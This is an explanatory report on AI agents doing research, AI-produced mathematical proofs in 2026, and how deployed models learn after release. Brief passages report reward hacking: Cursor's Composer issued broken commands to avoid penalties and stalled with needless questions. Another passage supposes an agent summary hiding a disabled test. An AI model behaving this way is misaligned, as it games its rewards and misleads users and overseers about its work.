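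*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, shows more directly how much agents depend on such material. For two weeks, two agents running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time and lets contestants change only the optimizer and related settings. After about 10,000 runs, the Opus agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

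Both agents relied on variants of Muon that people were publishing at the time. In one stage, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and the agents failed to beat the baseline. They later restarted with newer human methods available and set the record. In this case the agents had a limited reach, as in the apple-picking model, but human discoveries kept bringing more ideas within it.

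Prime Intellect then repeated the test without internet access, using 18 models and 153 runs. The agents started from 3,290 steps and knew only that a better method existed. The best human claim was 2,600. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* gives the best result for each model, including these:

| Model | Steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |
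| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |

The runs lasted for different lengths of time, but Fable 5 and Opus 5 also led when Prime Intellect compared models on equal budgets. The apple-picking model predicts both that newer models will reach further and that progress will start with a burst. Fable 5 saved 280 steps on its first day and needed almost eight more days to save another 284, so its progress slowed sharply but was far from stopping.

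The runs also contain small examples of discoveries opening up and using up others. Opus 5 retuned a setting after other parts of the recipe had changed, and this time it got a new record. Fable 5 found pairs of changes that helped when combined, though each change alone made training worse. Kimi K3, an openly available model, removed two mechanisms behind its previous record because a newer change had made them useless.

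None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The winning ingredients all resembled published ones, and some of the models may have recalled them from training. In an earlier METR test that started agents from an old speedrun record, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and then did so. Closing most of the gap to a human record is therefore easier than extending that record by the same amount.

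The lack of new ideas doesn't seem to come mainly from the software around the models. *Prime Agent* (2026) ran the same models on this task with different software and found that the choice of software had little effect on the final records. *Athanor* (2026) let agents carry out research from start to finish on the later stages of training. It found that once experiments were easy to run, the clearest limit was the diversity of the agents' ideas.

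### The budget at which people overtake agents

METR's July 2026 study quantifies the apple-picking comparison using an agent's expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which the agent and people would achieve the same improvement. The agent does better than people on smaller budgets and worse on larger ones. In the worked example above, the horizon is 0.69 units.

METR ran six models on the speedrun, starting from record 78, a time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. Training times vary from run to run, so METR repeated the promising solutions many times to see which gains were real.

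The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were only noise, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. Gains of this size match one or two typical human contributions.

The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to accept, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. His favourite was GPT-5.5's overhaul of the code that feeds text into training, the kind of improvement people often contribute. He would have rejected some others because they worked only at the exact accuracy target. The changes he would accept accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

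These results fit the apple-picking model fairly well, with one exception. The older AI models levelled off almost at once, but the newest ones kept gaining a roughly equal amount each time their spending doubled, well into the thousands of dollars. Their returns diminished but did not hit the hard ceiling in the simple model. The starting point also included improvements that earlier agents had found. In the apple-picking model, this leaves less for the next agent to find and shortens its horizon.

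The dollar figures depend heavily on how much human progress costs. If a 1% speed-up cost people $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon of Opus 4.8 would fall from $3,300 to $120. At $10,000, it would rise to $14,400. The difference between the oldest and newest models is more reliable, because a model that finds nothing has a horizon of zero however much human progress costs.

The study also covers only agents working alone. People who use agents to test their own ideas might do better than either people or agents alone. The Prime Intellect experiment gives some reason to expect this, since its agents made good use of new methods that people had developed.

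One of the two contributors METR interviewed said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute", which seems to contradict Weitzman. But a speedrun entry trains in under two minutes, so testing an idea is unusually quick. Even so, both contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. In a field where each test takes months or years, a large supply of plausible ideas would help much less, and Weitzman's limit would matter far more.

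## What AI systems have discovered and what has been built on it

Muon, the optimizer invented for the nanoGPT speedrun, opened a new line of research because other people improved it and then trained much larger models with it. It isn't clear that anyone has yet built on the AI agents' gains on training code in this way. We can judge AI results in other fields by whether other researchers used the result, or the method behind it, to get something they couldn't get before.

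A result can fail this test even if it is correct and important. It can also pass before anyone has checked it, because mathematicians often prove theorems of the form "if this is true, then so is that". Claiming a result, checking it and building on it are therefore separate matters. Most of the recent evidence comes from mathematics, where AI systems have produced hundreds of results in a few months.

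### Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, some of which have had hardly any attention. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive, Kevin Weil, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. But the model had found solutions that were already in print, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on the problems, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

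Terence Tao took the episode as a sign that AI is useful for searching the literature. He has since kept a public list of AI contributions to Erdős problems, which separates new proofs from partial results and from solutions that turned out to exist already. He warns that the problems vary enormously in difficulty and that people rarely report failed attempts.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős (September 2026) fixes the problems and the budget in advance so that failures are reported along with successes. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model at the time, solved 2 of the 68 open problems.

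The best-known Erdős problem that an AI system has settled is to find the most pairs of points that can be exactly one unit apart when many points are placed on a plane. Erdős conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than the number of points, and in May 2026 OpenAI published a disproof by an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the disproof has already inspired further work in both fields. That would pass the test, but the claim comes from the company that made the model.

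The ten advances themselves, announced by OpenAI around the start of August, are less clear. OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each, but Willison pointed out that it hadn't said how many problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Those two look more like the next steps in research that people had already started.

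### Navier–Stokes and what a computer check covers

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. A Millennium Prize Problem, worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. OpenAI released a solution on 8 September 2026. Its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*.

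The machine-checkable version of the proof is written in Lean, a formal language. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study in which Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code still solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

So there is better evidence for the theorem than for the paper. That matters for the test, because other mathematicians would learn a new method from the paper. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, notes that researchers now use Lean to claim a theorem before writing it up in a way people can follow.

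On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result, in which a singularity forms without any outside force pushing the fluid. The two were already working on a rival proof in September, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, so their result is weak evidence that OpenAI's solution helped anyone.

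### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, about 9% of the roughly 4,000 it had given an unreleased model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. The claimed full solutions cover about 6% of the problems the model tried.

The average result took as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000, excluding failed attempts. If every attempt cost the same, each full solution would have cost about 17 times as much with failures included, which is still cheap for a problem that specialists had failed to solve.

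About 42% of the manuscripts came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026), a sceptical paper from the same month, warns that automatic translation from English into Lean isn't always reliable, and calls most of the manuscripts unreadable. International Business Times reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* that OpenAI's outside advisory group of mathematicians did not endorse the results.

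OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also repaired 14 other manuscripts, and Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for research at this level.

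Other manuscripts in the release depend on each other too. One claims that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new results from the release, neither of which had been confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. An AI system that builds on its own results could make progress very quickly, but it could also spread a mistake through many papers before anyone notices.

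### A partial result on the Riemann hypothesis

The most important October manuscript concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter are complex numbers with a real part between 0 and 1, so they lie in a vertical strip. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that they all lie on its centre line, where the real part is 1/2. Until October 2026 mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the strip's edges.

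OpenAI's manuscript claims that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Because the zeros are symmetric about the centre line, none could then have a real part below 1/8 either, so a quarter of the strip would be empty. The standard estimate of how many primes there are below a number x would be off by at most roughly x^(7/8), compared with roughly x^(1/2) under the full Riemann hypothesis. For x = 10^80, these limits are about 10^70 and 10^40.

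Mathematicians call this the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and it has been checked more than most of the release. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard Lean definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for mistranslation. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that human experts have also worked through the argument. One of them, Alexander Dunn, calls the argument "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". It relies in part on techniques that he and Maksym Radziwiłł pioneered.

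Others began building on it within days. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026), dated 12 October, keeps OpenAI's formulas but changes their parameters to lower the 7/8 limit, and comes with Lean proofs. *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) studies related functions for other number systems.

Some of these papers use OpenAI's result without checking it. *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) is about a number that is zero if the Riemann hypothesis is true and positive if it is false. The best proven upper limit was 0.2. OpenAI's result alone gives 0.28125, but combining it with a new comparison method lowers the limit to 0.13963. The paper states that this limit is conditional on OpenAI's theorem. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*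 (2026) also assumes OpenAI's results.

OpenAI also claimed to have proved that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist, and William Banks did check that proof, in a paper that shows what such a check involves. Landau–Siegel zeros are hypothetical zeros, extremely close to 1, of certain relatives of the zeta function. Because mathematicians couldn't rule them out, they have long had to settle for weaker theorems about primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. *On the OpenAI proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist* (Banks, 2026) explains that such a zero would force most primes into one of two classes. The proof then constructs a nonzero whole number that would be divisible by high powers of the primes in that class.

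That makes the number very large, but a separate calculation limits its size. If every relevant prime were in that class, the main part of the number's logarithm would have to be both at least some quantity and at most 13/16 of that quantity, which is impossible. Banks then works out how close to 1 a zero can be before this contradiction appears.

OpenAI's proof was terse and showed only that there is some minimum distance between the zero and 1. Banks rewrote the proof line by line, starting from a draft he had made with Claude's help, and found a value for that minimum. For a function with conductor q (a whole number that measures its complexity), the zero must be at least 0.003 ÷ ln q away from 1. Banks believes the argument is sound but asks for independent scrutiny because the result is so important.

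The quasi-Riemann result clearly passes the test, but the follow-up papers mostly improve a number or extend a theorem to a closely related case. At least two of them had AI help. Six weeks after the release, a stronger theorem made much of this work obsolete.

### The full Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, along with a generalised version that covers the functions in Banks's paper. He released 17 million lines of Lean code but no readable proof. Nearly all of OpenAI's October results came from a simple prompt, but Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* stresses that Alpöge's expertise played a major role over many rounds of work with Claude. Alpöge writes that he proposed combining two ideas from a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them, and that Claude far outpaced him after that.

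The check took a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems, certified that the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly this statement, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that both versions passed his own checks and assume nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

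People trust the proof much more than they understand it. A version in ordinary language runs to about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge's earlier figure of over 250,000 was a joke, according to Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide reduces the problem to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. On 2 December, Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page account of the central argument, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). At about the same time, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human fully understood the proof yet, as International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

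Some benefits of the Riemann hypothesis proof don't depend on understanding it. Mathematicians have spent decades proving theorems that assume the hypothesis, and those theorems now hold without that assumption. This is a large gain, but it comes from existing work and can happen only once. The proof also made some recent results obsolete. Every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, so there is no reason to keep lowering the 7/8 limit for that function, and the constant recently shown to be at most 0.13963 is zero.

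A new line of research would need the method to work elsewhere, and there is an early sign that it does. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced an extension of the Riemann proof to zeta functions for two large families of number systems. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that an independent check confirmed that the code compiles. By early December the extension had still not been fully confirmed, because the code takes three theorems from the literature as axioms and somebody has to check that it states them correctly.

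It's also unclear how much sooner the proof came because of AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing a 900-page proof without AI and had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, AI may have led to a proof only slightly sooner, though the two proofs could lead to quite different research.

### Algorithms and proteins

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better programs. A language model suggests changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the system uses the best versions as the starting point for the next changes. Google reports that one scheduling rule found this way recovers 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources, and that a faster kernel cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. The reported savings are useful, but a rule tuned to Google's data centres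 gives outside researchers little to build on.

AlphaEvolve's mathematical results have had more influence. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) using 48 multiplications instead of 49, but the method needed complex numbers. About a month later, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) derived a version that doesn't need them in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. This passes the test on a small scale. Researchers have also used AlphaEvolve's problems to test later systems, such as TTT-Discover.

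DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 in 2021 and later made more than 200 million predicted protein structures freely available. *A conserved fertilization complex bridges sperm and egg in vertebrates* (Deneke et al., 2024) used AlphaFold to search for proteins that help sperm attach to eggs. AlphaFold predicted that the protein TMEM81 forms a complex with two others already known to be involved, and experiments in zebrafish and mice supported the prediction.

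A 2025 analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental protein structures, and that these were more likely to differ from known ones. A predicted structure makes experimental data easier to interpret, which may be why these researchers submitted more experimental structures rather than fewer. The 40% may overstate the effect, because laboratories that adopted AlphaFold early may have been more productive anyway.

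### Who did the research

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, much of the discovery may have come from slow laboratory work that the AI system didn't speed up. Measuring Claude's share would require knowing what the group had already worked out.

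Kirgis and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by giving agents research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

Two projects are far too few to give a success rate, but they suggest that an agent can run experiments without being able to tell whether they answer the question. That is a serious weakness in fields that have no automatic checker like Lean.

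### More papers on fewer topics

AI may affect science as a whole differently from how it affects the scientists who use it. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, and compared its classifications with those of experts.

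Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. To measure the range of topics, they placed the papers in a mathematical space where similar subjects lie close together. Research that used AI covered 4.63% less of this space, and later papers that cited it cited one another 22% less. They suggest that AI draws scientists towards subjects that already have plenty of data.

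The study was observational, so it can't show that AI tripled anyone's output. Ambitious scientists with large budgets may be more likely both to adopt AI and to publish a lot. The range of research also shrank only slightly, and most of the papers predate language-model agents. Still, if the pattern holds, AI could raise the number of findings while leaving fewer people working in the neglected areas where a new line of research might start.

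### Why the record is hard to read

The October results were only two months old by early December. A paper that improves a limit can appear in six days, as the first one on the 7/8 result did, but a new method may take years to spread into other fields. AlphaFold's influence on experimental work became measurable only after several years. We would therefore expect a lack of deep follow-up research on the newest results whether or not they turn out to be fruitful.

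Laboratories also decide which proofs and models to release. On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, has a sound foundation. It is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so nobody else can check it or build on it. OpenAI also hasn't released the model behind its October results. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, recommends that if someone claims a single agent solved a problem in one attempt, people treat the claim as unverified until others can reproduce the result.

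Even when everything is public, people check results much more slowly than AI systems produce them. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a set of research questions from leading mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Lean has since made some of that review very fast, but experts still have to work out what a proof means and where else its ideas might apply before other researchers can use the method and not only the theorem.

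## What deployed models learn after release

As of December 2026, developers still normally freeze a model's weights when they release it, and no leading general-purpose model is publicly known to change its weights during use. Claude's memory of past chats, for example, is a separate database that the model can consult. Transformer compares this to the film *Memento*, whose main character can't form new memories, so he tattoos clues on himself.

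Some narrower commercial systems have weights that change in response to what users do. The software company Cursor repeatedly retrains its coding model, Composer, on how people respond to it. Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, retrains openly available models for individual businesses. But this training happens separately, and the version people are using doesn't change until a new one replaces it.

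The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment from November that came closer to a model teaching itself. An open model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly. It received graded answers to practice maths problems and could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit. Its best edit raised accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. However, every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't build on one another.

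### From the current session to the next release

A deployed system can improve in several ways, which the table lists from fastest to slowest.

| Route | What it stores | How long it lasts | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current input | The session so far | Until the session ends | One user |
| Session summary | A shortened version of the session | Usually until the task ends | One user |
| Memory files | Facts and preferences, as text | Until someone deletes or replaces them | One user or team |
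| Stored skills and instructions | Procedures, as text or code | Until they stop working | Anyone with a copy |
| Fine-tuning for one customer | Changes to the weights | Until the customer changes models | One customer |
| Frequent retraining on usage | New weights | Until a later version loses the lesson | All users |
| Next model release | New weights | Until a later version loses the lesson | All users |

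A model can use new information in its current input immediately, but mistakes remain there as well as lessons. If an agent misreads a file at the start of a session, the misreading is still in its input fifty steps later, along with everything the agent has concluded from it.

When a session becomes too long for the model's input, the software can replace the older part with a summary. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, do this automatically. The agent then has to work from whatever the summary kept. A summary might include that all the tests passed but leave out that the agent had disabled one.

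Memory files outlast the session and keep the input short. In tests on business tasks, *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) found that agents with their full history used 5.42 million input tokens, compared with 2.13 million for agents with an index of notes. The notes kept useful results, such as how a database was organised, without the long search that had produced them. When the system that wrote the notes could also explore the live environment, the figure fell to 1.69 million. The main danger is that notes become outdated when the environment changes, and an agent that relies on an outdated note may do worse than one with no notes.

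Stored skills are notes about how to do something. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory methods, warns that a stored procedure tends to lose the evidence behind it. A procedure that worked only because of a quirk in one benchmark can be stored as a general skill. The survey therefore recommends checking skills before reusing them, keeping old versions and retiring skills that no longer work.

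This advice has some experimental support. Wang (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, tested automatic methods for improving agents and found that gains built on one another only when the process also guarded against losing earlier ones. According to *ContinualSkillBench*, stronger models benefit more reliably than weaker ones from maintaining a set of skills.

A business can also adjust a model's weights to suit its own work. Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers do this to Gemini models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds a small set of trainable ones. The Trajectory service connects an open model to a customer's software, collects data on how well the model performs and retrains it automatically. Inc. Russia reports that the AI companies Harvey and Rogo use Trajectory to teach models the finer points of contract analysis and business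 valuation.

Small additions to a model's weights, such as those made with LoRA, can't teach it everything. Transformer compares LoRA to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for changing a few recipes but not for turning the book into a motorcycle repair manual. The additions also fit only the model they were trained with, so a customer who switches to a better model has to train new ones.

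Cursor's Composer is the best-documented case of frequent retraining. In March 2026 Cursor described turning users' reactions into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. It trains on real sessions because users are much harder to simulate than their computers.

The reported gains are modest. According to daily.dev, a site that summarised Cursor's post, Composer 1.5's edits survived 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13% and delays fell by 10.3%. These are Cursor's own figures, and they mostly measure how well the model suits its users. They don't measure whether it can now solve problems it couldn't solve before.

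Retraining also taught Composer some bad habits. It sometimes issued broken commands, because these let it avoid the penalty for a bad result. It also put off making edits by asking users unnecessary questions. Cursor's engineers had to correct the rewards, since the model was scoring well under the existing ones.

It isn't clear how much of this learning lasts from one major version to the next. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If Cursor starts again from Kimi K2.5 for each major version, the new model can learn from users of earlier versions only through the data Cursor has kept.

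The next model release is the slowest route, although releases now come quickly. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that in November Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely used index. By December, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. A new release can bring large improvements to everyone at once, but a lesson that mattered to one laboratory may never reach the training data.

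A new release can also be worse in some respects. In *AI #197*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra very intelligent but thought it had become less useful in many ways. He kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes.

### Telling learning from ability

A system that does well on its fiftieth task may have learned from the first forty-nine, or it may have been good at such tasks all along. To separate the two, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, run each system twice on the same tasks. In one run it can use its experience of earlier tasks, and in the other it starts every task afresh. The difference between the scores is the gain from experience, which they divide by the room the system had to improve:

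gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

Suppose a system scores 60 out of 100 without experience and 70 with it. It gained 10 of the 40 points available, so its gain is 25%. A weaker system that goes from 20 to 40 also has a gain of 25%, because it gained 20 of the 80 points available. The two systems learned equally well by this measure, but most people would still rather use the first because it scores higher.

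The benchmark covers six areas, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker. Each has hidden structure that a model can't know in advance but can learn from experience. In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar collection of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent can make up to 15 queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the database changes its table names and formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

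In another task, the agent estimates from 90 successive scans which parts of a radio band are in use. Transmitters can fall silent for long periods, so an agent that looks only at the latest scan will miss some of them.

The table shows some of the results. The score is average performance over the whole run, on a scale where 0% is GPT-5.4's performance without any experience and 100% is the maximum.

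| Memory method | Model | Gain | Score | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the input | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | $38.60 |
| Mem0 (retrieves relevant notes) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18.30 |
| Full history in the input | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Full history in the input | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | 10.2% | $49.60 |
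| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 3.5% | $31.50 |
| ACE (keeps a playbook) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 4.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 8.0% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. The best result did come from keeping the full history, but Mem0 gained as much with GPT-5.4, and the notepad gained more with Gemini 3.1 Pro (9.4% compared with 6.2%). Many of the differences are also smaller than the measurement uncertainty.

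It is clearer that every system missed most of the possible improvement. Even the top system made nearly all its gains in three of the six areas: sales, radio and databases. It improved very little at poker, working in an unfamiliar codebase or predicting disease outbreaks from earlier studies. In the outbreak task, agents seemed to mistake coincidences in the data for real patterns. In the database task, some formed a wrong belief early and kept it after being told their answers were wrong.

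Asawa and colleagues tested whether learning carried over when a task's conditions changed by looking separately at the first problem after each change. An agent has had no feedback on the new conditions by then, so any gain must come from older experience. GPT-5.4 showed almost no gain on these problems, either with its full history or with ACE, so most of what it had learned was useful only while conditions stayed the same.

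The newest model in the study came out in April 2026, so later ones may do better. The study tested only systems that keep text, and none that update their weights. The low scores therefore show that notes and long inputs worked poorly on these tasks, but not that weight updates would have worked better.

Such results depend heavily on the choice of tasks, because no memory system can help much if later tasks have little to do with earlier ones. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) therefore arranged tasks in coding, research and reasoning so that later tasks could reuse partial solutions, evidence or methods from earlier ones. It compared these sequences with ordinary ones, where overlap wasn't guaranteed.

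The designed sequences separated good memory systems from bad ones much more clearly than ordinary sequences did. On ordinary sequences, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents worse, even though Shu and colleagues had built a system that filters out unreliable experiences before storing them. So a benchmark of related tasks is good for comparing memory systems but probably overstates how much they help in everyday work.

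### Which changes notes can handle

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) directly compares written notes with weight updates. The study applied eight methods to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and exposed it to different kinds of change in stages. Two methods changed only text. GEPA rewrites the model's standing instructions, and ACE adds to a playbook. After each stage, the researchers tested the model on earlier, current and later stages to see what it had forgotten and whether it was better prepared for what came next.

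The first kind of change was a new subject. The model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, and then about biology, with 500 examples of each. GEPA raised finance performance by almost 40% during the finance stage, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. Self-distillation, which trains the model on new material while keeping its answers close to its earlier ones, was the only method that finished at or above its starting level in all three subjects.

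GEPA's poor result may have more to do with how it stores notes than with notes in general. It keeps rewriting a single set of instructions, so notes on biology can displace notes on finance. A system could instead keep a separate file for each subject and open the relevant one, which is harder to do with weights.

The second test used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. The model had to learn the new facts without losing the ones that hadn't changed. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, at 0.24 out of 1, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation lowered the score on unchanged facts even more, from about 0.30 to 0.15. Among the methods that changed the weights, a form of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, best balanced learning new facts with retaining old ones.

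None of these scores is good, and for a single changed fact it is simpler to let the model look it up. Researchers at Georgia Tech found something similar when they tested a training method called Synapse on invented news events set between 2030 and 2035. Inc. Russia reports that Synapse beat other methods by the widest margin on questions that required connecting several events. But for exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed, looking up the answer in a database still worked better.

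Slow trends are harder to write down. In the third test, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Each report carries only a very weak signal. ACE fitted the past years better but failed to predict future ones, and GEPA produced generic advice about financial analysis. With self-distillation, accuracy on future years rose to about 62%.

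That result calls for some caution. The reports end in 2020, so the last of these figures can cover very few years. In a year when most shares move in the same direction, a model can also score well above 50% by always giving the same answer.

In the fourth test, the agent's own actions changed its environment. For example, it might have to create a Gmail label, rename it and then apply it to a particular email. An ACE playbook raised a larger Qwen model's success rate on three-step tasks from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training the small model on successful attempts raised its success rate from zero to 40%, but those attempts came from a stronger AI model, so this was closer to imitating that model than to learning from experience. All systems' success rates fell close to zero on ten-step tasks.

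These tests suggest that notes work well for lessons that can be stated in a few sentences, such as a procedure, the layout of a database or a single new fact. They work much less well when the lesson is spread across thousands of examples and no single example shows it clearly. As models improve, notes will probably work for a wider range of lessons. Qwen3-8B is far smaller than the leading models and ran without step-by-step reasoning, and a better model can write better notes and use them better.

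### Whether notes and long inputs are enough

In a widely read blog post from June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called language models' lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and predicted that nobody would solve it within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed with him. Transformer similarly argues that employees are valuable largely because they learn their jobs gradually. A company can give a frozen model longer instructions every month, but the model starts each session without having learned from earlier ones.

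Two months after Patel's post, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". He has also suggested that AI may not need it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert goes further, arguing that developers can keep scaling up existing systems until nobody can tell the result from human learning. Mowshowitz claims only that frozen models would transform the world even if continual learning never arrived.

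Some of these claims are compatible, because Patel mainly asks what it would take for AI to be truly general, while Mowshowitz asks whether AI without continual learning can still have a large effect. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 strongly support Mowshowitz, since none is known to have required a model that updated its weights from its own work. The results from Continual Learning Bench support Patel, because the best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain from experience.

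Patel and Lambert disagree about whether most of what people learn on the job can be put into words. If it can, longer inputs and better notes should gradually close the gap. If much of it is closer to the weak pattern in the annual reports, even very long notes will fail to capture it. The evidence so far suggests that jobs involve both kinds of learning, but nobody has measured how much of each.

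Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made the most testable prediction, that continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. He didn't define "satisfying", so whether the prediction comes true depends partly on the standard used.

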